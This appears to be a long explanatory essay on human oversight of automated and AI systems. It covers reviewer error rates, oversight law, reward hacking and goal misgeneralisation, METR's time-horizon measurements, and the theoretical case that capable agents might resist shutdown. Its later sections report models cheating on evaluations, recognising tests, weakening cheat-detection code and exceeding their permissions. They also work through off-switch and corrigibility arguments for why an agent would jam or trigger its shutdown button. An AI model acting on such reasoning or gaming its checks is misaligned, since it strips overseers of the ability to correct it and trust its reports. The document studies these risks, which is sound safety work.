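Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. Reviewers spend a minute on each action, catch 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones. The reviews will take about 17 hours a day, which is the work of just over two full-time people. Each day, the reviewers will catch 3 harmful actions, miss 2 and wrongly stop about 50 harmless ones.

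Only about one stop in 18 is justified, so colleagues will soon complain about the delays. The reviewers make the right decision 94.8% of the time, but a reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.5% of the time, so a manager who judged on accuracy alone would prefer that reviewer.

Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, reviewers who catch 60% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 5% of harmless ones have a d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, of about 1.9. Suppose they respond to the complaints by demanding more evidence before stopping an action, until they wrongly stop only 1% of harmless actions. If their d′ stays the same, they will then catch only about a third of the harmful ones.

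If the volume of actions rises tenfold and the proportion of harmful actions stays the same, the company can hire more reviewers or review a smaller share of the actions.

| | 1,000 actions, all reviewed | 10,000 actions, all reviewed | 10,000 actions, random tenth reviewed | 10,000 actions, filter picks a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hours of review | 17 | 167 | 17 | 17 |
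| Caught | 3 | 30 | 3 | 24 |
| Not caught | 2 | 20 | 47 | 26 |
| False alarms | 50 | 498 | 50 | 48 |

Full review would take about 21 people working eight-hour days, and 20 harmful actions would still get through. If the original reviewers checked every action, they would have six seconds for each. The last column assumes an automatic filter that sends reviewers 1,000 actions, including 80% of the harmful ones. This approach catches eight times as many harmful actions as a random sample for the same amount of work, but its success depends on the filter, and nobody reviews the 10 harmful actions the filter misses.

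The 60% catch rate may be too high. The students caught 60% at the start of the 6% version of the dot experiment but only 24% by the end, and harmful actions in this example are 12 times rarer than those dots. A second reviewer would raise the catch rate to 84% if the two people's mistakes were independent, but both might well accept the same plausible explanation for a harmful action.

Whether the review is worth doing depends on the stakes. Preventing three deleted databases a day would easily justify 17 hours of work and 50 interruptions, but preventing three clumsy e-mails would not.

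### Rules and blame

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, and an agency can technically comply with such a rule by having an official rubber-stamp the output. Another 14 rely on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, but officials often use this discretion badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The other seven documents ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

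Such rules can make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court still let judges consider the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and in that case the court's doubts about COMPAS still apply.

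The evidence that people are unreliable overseers is stronger than the evidence that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems. Showing that the rules have this effect would require cases in which an agency or court would have rejected a system without an oversight rule. *Loomis* comes close because the court made discretion a condition of using the algorithm. There is also some evidence that human oversight can work. Green cites a study of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overruled many of its errors. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm.

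A nominal overseer can also take the blame for other people's decisions. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features were disabled when Uber's software was driving. The driver had neglected the task, but Mackworth had found that people do this kind of task badly.

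Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry and because the technicians could not see the fault. Elish's cases illustrate a pattern of blaming operators but can't show how common it is. The pattern weakens control over the system as a whole, because a company that can blame an operator has less reason to correct its design.

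### What would make control meaningful?

Green notes that campaigners and governments have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons requires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that, for any outcome, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

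A drone might circle a battlefield and attack anything with the shape and heat of a tank. Its commander has reason to destroy enemy tanks, but also to spare a surrendering crew or an ambulance parked beside one of the tanks. If the drone responds only to shape and heat, it will attack in every case, so it fails the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition if the commander doesn't know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and if the engineers who do know never expected anyone to use it near farms.

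Adding an operator who approves each strike may not help. An operator with a few seconds and a blurred image can't see a white flag, and may understand the drone no better than the commander does. However, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might meet both conditions on the open sea, if an officer who understands it first checks that no other aircraft are near. The conditions therefore explain why human approval of each use of force is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. They are less useful as a test, because they don't specify how many reasons a machine must track, or whose reasons take priority when the commander and nearby villagers disagree.

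### When review works

Human review takes time, so it suits actions that can wait. Bainbridge thought people could handle a shutdown if the plant could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built.

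Reviewers should also see only the few cases that matter most. A company can block some actions outright, let software check whatever requires no judgement, and save human approval for steps that are hard or impossible to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest showing related actions together, so that a reviewer can judge a finished piece of work instead of each action separately.

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come only from the system under review. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of what it did can also reveal discrepancies.

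Reviewers must know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and must be free to act on it. They therefore need regular practice without the AI, and should not have targets that reward fast approval. They also should not review actions that they would benefit from.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' performance by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. The National Academies' review cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later did better when signals were rare. Bainbridge cautioned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so it is probably safer to tell reviewers that some errors are tests. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but they acknowledge that this is workplace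 surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

Training operators is expensive, and it does not become less so as the machine improves. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

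## What changes when a system is generally capable?

Knight's router traded far too fast for anyone to follow, but it could only trade. Its programmers had written every action it could take, and they misjudged only when and how often it would act. People usually lose control of narrow automation this way, when the machine does a known thing in the wrong circumstances. A general-purpose system can fail like that too, but it might also pursue a goal nobody chose, using methods nobody specified, and produce work that looks finished.

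| | Narrow automation | General-purpose AI agent | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | A short list that engineers wrote | Whatever code, a browser and its accounts allow | Degree |
| How goals get in | Mostly explicit rules | Mostly training, then users' instructions | Degree |
| Predictability outside tested conditions | Engineers can often work it out from the rules | Nobody can work it out from the model's insides | Degree |
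| Representing its overseers | Usually absent | Can describe how people will check its work, and sometimes recognises a test | Close to a difference in kind |
| Finding new means | Absent, or confined to one task | Can write a new tool or try another route | Degree |
| Ease of copying | Easy, but a copy needs the same machinery around it | Easy, and a copy can do many jobs on suitable computers | Little difference in copying, much in what a copy can do |
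| Visibility of failure | Often physical or financial, and soon obvious | May look like success | Degree |

The actions a system can take depend on its owner as well as the model. A model that only answers questions can't delete a database, but the same model can if someone gives it a command line and a password.

Boeing's engineers could have worked out from MCAS's rule what it would do with a false sensor reading, but nobody can predict a large language model's behaviour this way because it depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training. Testing only partly makes up for this because these systems' abilities are so uneven. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image. People who see a system pass a hard test may wrongly expect it to handle easier tasks,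 because a person who passes a hard exam can nearly always answer the easy questions.

The ability to represent overseers matters because testing assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. MCAS had no representation of a pilot. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The narrow software in Volkswagen's diesel cars also recognised emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed it to. A general-purpose model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

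Any software is easy to copy, and Boeing installed its MCAS flight-control software on every 737 MAX. Regulators could still ground the fleet because they knew where each aircraft was. A company can withdraw an AI model if it has kept the weights, the numbers that make the model work, secret, but no one can withdraw every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and describes their release as irreversible.

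### How training can instil the wrong goal

Samuel chose the goal of his checkers program and let the machine find the weights. Modern developers leave far more to training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, each result is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose how to score the results but do not write a goal into the system, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue.

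Goal misspecification happens when the score leaves out something people want. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's points as the score. They assumed that earning points would lead the program to finish the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them, even as its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It never finished the race, but its score was on average about 20% higher than human players' scores.

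The circling is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the score, called misspecification. An agent that writes code can go further and tamper with the check itself, for example by editing the tests its program is supposed to pass.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when a system is rewarded for the right thing. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent only for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

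"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward in every level, so training on those levels could not favour one over the other. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and collected the coin only when it was on the way.

The agent kept its skill in the new levels but used it to pursue the wrong goal. If it had just become confused, it would have fallen into the first pit. Whether it had a goal in any richer sense is debatable, since "go right" may describe its behaviour without corresponding to anything inside the network. But that description is enough for someone trying to control the agent to predict the failure.

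The researchers also found that moving the coin in even a small percentage of training levels made the agent miss it much less often. This remedy works if someone has already noticed that the coin and the right-hand wall appear together in training. A general-purpose model's training could contain an enormous number of such coincidences. For example, giving a correct answer and giving an answer that the reviewer will believe earn the same reward whenever the reviewer is right.

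### Do these failures persist?

Reward hacking certainly occurs in generally capable systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended on how cheating was scored, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The model very likely cheated often on the longer tasks, since the scoring rule made such a large difference.

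Newer models may be better at staying within their permissions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The drop suggests that developers can reduce this tendency through training. The result is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves outside the test, because OpenAI designed both the model and the test, and models sometimes recognise tests.

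Evidence of misgeneralisation in current models is less direct, because researchers cannot rearrange a language model's environment as neatly as a CoinRun level. The closest case may be an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of runs. The documents made cheating more likely, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for ordinary models. But the spread from cheating to other misconduct shows that training can teach a model more than its designers intended.

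### How long a task can an agent complete alone?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines in terms of human effort. METR first finds or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve can be written as

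p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 1.4, and that the model would complete only about 28% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

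A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than people do. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length, which the curve does not show. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

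In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. METR was running out of long tasks by then, and Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

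METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses a longer and more varied set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. This is a tenfold increase each year.

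The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for the uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

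A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can mark them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, the staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest real research tasks their agents could complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports results of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

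The contrast with a working week is partly due to Naam's stricter success rate, which was 80% rather than the 50% used in METR's headline figures. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. OpenAI's figures suggest a longer horizon at roughly a 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. So a working week is a fair figure for coding tasks that a computer can check, while a few hours is more accurate for messier research. At an 80% success rate, the figure may be only minutes.

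### Longer tasks and fewer checks

Suppose a manager checks an agent's work each time it finishes a task. If the agent does 40 hours' worth of human work in 15-minute tasks, the manager has 160 chances to correct it, but if it does the same work as one task, the manager has only one chance, at the end. A misunderstanding in the first hour could then affect the other 39. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, the whole job takes eight hours, and the manager may not look at it until the next morning.

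Mistakes also accumulate within a run. If each of 100 actions has an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 39%. But the errors may not be independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, though one model that reasoned at length before each step was still fairly accurate after 100 turns.

It is better for a manager to check the few actions that affect the outside world than to ask for a report every 15 minutes, which would give up much of the time saved and bring back approval fatigue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the run: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A rule requiring approval for outgoing messages would have shown the message to someone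 before it was sent, without requiring approval for the other actions. Such rules are harder to write for an agent that can run its own code, because a script may send a message without using the tool that the rule covers.

People are giving AI agents longer jobs anyway. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

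### Machines that design better machines

The gap between what machines can do and what people can check might widen much faster than this. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

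That condition is easy to overlook. People would need to have control of the first machine before its successors exist, because they might not understand those successors well enough to correct them. Wiener's argument from speed therefore applies to the design of machines as well as their operation.

The argument depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first new generation takes two years to design, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them arrive within four years, however many there are. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and a new generation arrives every two years. Good's premises do not show which case is closer to the truth. Experiments also need chips and electricity, and a cleverer designer may still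 have to wait for both.

Agents now do part of this work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

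If AI makes research twice as fast and the speed-up stays at two, ten years of progress takes five. That is a large effect, but Good's intelligence explosion requires each gain to increase the speed-up further. Choosing what to work on may be the bottleneck, because models are weakest at tasks that call for judgement. Forecasts differ widely on how long that will last.

### Does general capability require a general agent?

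The engineer K. Eric Drexler accepted that AI could automate its own development but rejected the idea that this would take the form of one machine improving itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that general capability could come from a large collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some would develop new services. A company looking for a drug could use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan the trials. Together, such services could do anything a brilliant general agent could, but no single system would need to pursue the company's goal from beginning to end. Improvement could still be very fast, but it would happen across an industry, and people could inspect and redirect it between stages.

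If Drexler is right, general capability doesn't require broad, lasting goals, so building a system with such goals is a choice. The main objection is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems which act will outcompete systems which only advise, because waiting for a person at every step is slow and expensive. On this view, people could keep the stages separate, but they would have to keep paying someone to connect them.

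Since then, the market has mostly developed as Branwen expected. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a sharp rise in agent releases during 2025, and rising levels of autonomy. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. They also found that more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven. But the figures fit poorly with a world of specialised services, because the same general model can do the literature search, the chemistry and the planning.

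Drexler's account describes how people use these agents better than it describes how companies build them. A typical Codex agent starts with a request and stops when the job is done. Someone running three agents at once has divided the work into pieces and can inspect each one. The agents look like a set of bounded services, even though they may all run on one general-purpose model. The bounds come from the length of the job and the permissions the user grants, and both can expand without any change to the model. An agent given a week's work and access to a company's e-mail is hardly a bounded service.

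Limiting a system to a narrow task also doesn't correct a bad goal. The system steering the boat in CoastRunners had only one task and still learned the wrong goal, but it could do no harm outside the game.

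## Why might a capable system resist correction or shutdown?

The researchers who trained the CoastRunners program could stop it at any time, change the score and train it again. Most software is this easy to correct, and even MCAS could not keep its motor running after a crew cut the power. An agent that can write code, copy files and send messages has more ways to keep itself running. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied whether it would have a reason to use them.

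In their work, a machine "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably picks the first when it could have either, whether or not it has feelings.

### The argument from instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He expected these drives to appear even in systems with harmless goals unless designers explicitly counteracted them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later summed up the case for self-protection as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a system can't complete its task if it has been shut down.

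The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated this idea without assuming anything about what machines are like. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals can be, so people can't assume that a very capable system will have goals they like. They may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because many different goals require the same intermediate steps. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have good reason to do something, such as fill out a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

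Applied to correction and shutdown, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system has a goal that lies some way in the future, and it chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it is still running later and still has the same goal.
3. People might switch it off or change its goal.
4. The system can foresee this and has some way to prevent it.
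5. Measured by its goal, preventing it gains more than it costs.
6. The system has no other aim, such as obeying people, that outweighs this gain.
7. The system will therefore try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.

Informal versions of the argument often leave out the premises about effort, risk and competing aims, and much of the dispute is about them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, admits that a billion dollars would be useful but is not at all likely to pursue it, because the effort would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly argues that someone with many uses for money may still refuse to rob a bank because of competing aims, even if sure of getting away with it.

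Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That claim is much stronger than the above argument's conclusion, which would be true of an agent that delayed a shutdown command for ten minutes to finish a report.

Bostrom also noted that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as something with the same goal carries on. It might therefore accept the shutdown of one copy but resist retraining, which could change its goal. Even so, an agent might sometimes change its own goals, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

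### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It models an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper then examines which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

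A small decision tree shows the idea:

```
Start
├── allow shutdown ──> Off
└── stay on ──> choose A, B or C
```

Suppose the agent stays permanently in whichever of the four end states (Off, A, B or C) it reaches, and only its long-run average reward matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so allowing shutdown is optimal in those cases and staying on is optimal in the other 18. These counts don't depend on the size of the rewards, because each assignment that favours shutdown yields three that favour staying on when Off's reward is swapped with that of A, B or C.

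Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's. The average is over possible rewards. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state that offers a choice of two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three outcomes, the power is 3/4.

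Their general result is that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure. The effect depends on foresight, since an agent that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to go either way in the tree.

The theorem does not show that trained systems will avoid shutdown, because it counts possible reward functions and developers do not choose among them at random. It also describes perfect optimisers, whereas a trained system may not pursue the reward it received in training, as the CoinRun agent showed. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but counting the possibilities still does not show which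 of them training will produce.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. If the tree had three kinds of shutdown, with the agent's files saved, deleted or handed to a successor, the two branches would have equal counts. "Power" here means having options, which an agent can gain without taking anything from anyone.

### When would a machine defer to a person?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

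Suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −5.

| Robot's choice | Average result if the action is good | Average result if it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for an overseer who errs 10% of the time | +9 | −0.5 | 8.05 |

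A perfect overseer stops the action only when it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.5 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfect overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the overseer's decision gives the robot information about what the overseer wants.

If the overseer errs 10% of the time in each direction, the robot does better by acting. Nearly all of the loss from waiting comes from the overseer stopping good actions. With these payoffs, the robot would wait only if the overseer's error rate were below about 5.3%. With the reviewers in the earlier example, who caught 60% of harmful actions and wrongly stopped 5% of harmless ones, the value of waiting would be 8.35, still less than the value of acting.

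The robot becomes more willing to wait if it is less certain that the action is good or if more is at stake. If the chance that the action is good falls to 60%, acting is worth 4 and waiting for the fallible overseer is worth 5.2. If the chance stays at 90% but a bad outcome would be worth −100, acting is worth −1 and waiting is worth 7.1. An overconfident machine is therefore hard to correct. Assuming that people err equally often whatever the stakes may underestimate them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled overseers who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

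Deference isn't always desirable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But a machine might wrongly treat competent adults the same way. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose.

The result depends on the person being the machine's only source of information about what is good. A machine with another source might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide whether to act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that if the person and the machine can each see things the other can't, the machine may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. In that situation, some measures that look like improvements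 can make the problem worse.

### Why rewarding shutdown fails

The off-switch game also assumes that the machine's goal is the person's good and that it is unsure only about the details. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined system built to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers believe they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. But it would still resist being switched off by anyone trying to stop it from drugging people.

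A system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction. It lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

To make the problem manageable, they studied a single shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent anyone from pressing it nor cause them to. Otherwise, it should do its normal work. It should also make sure any new agents it builds obey the button.

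The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for operating normally, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can give up 1 point to either jam the button or trick someone into pressing it.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
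| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent jams the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent tries to get itself shut down, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that its programmers will press it. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the reward is close to the value of carrying on. That value changes as the agent works, so good luck could raise it above the reward and give the agent a reason to jam the button.

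Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a way to keep the two values equal, called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues analysed a variation in which a correction term adjusts the reward for shutdown to match what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent then won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up any reward to make sure that the systems it builds, such as software to control construction machinery, obey a shutdown command. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it can still make an agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

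The version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analysed can also lead to strange behaviour. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 points if the button stays unpressed. The correction term makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

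Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that still had a reason to deceive people would look for methods that the definition of deception did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and recommends building agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped control and reached its off button, it would shut itself down, which would also warn its developers that it had become able to escape. However, the agent has to work while the button is out of reach, and might then have a reason to threaten or provoke people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this danger is not very serious. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024),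 the general problem of corrigibility was still unsolved nine years after Soares and colleagues described it.

### Can an agent be useful and leave the button alone?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether the difficulty was limited to particular reward schemes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions. The theorems suggest that the qualities that make an agent useful also tend to give it reasons to interfere with the shutdown button.

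Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press, and that its choice affects only the probability of a press. A theorem shows that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers a press. The conditions are roughly that the agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that, under these conditions, even well-intentioned agents will prevent shutdown if they expect to do more good by staying on.

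An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley also showed that useful agents will usually have one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short or a long run before shutdown. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must therefore prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want shutdown to come earlier or later.

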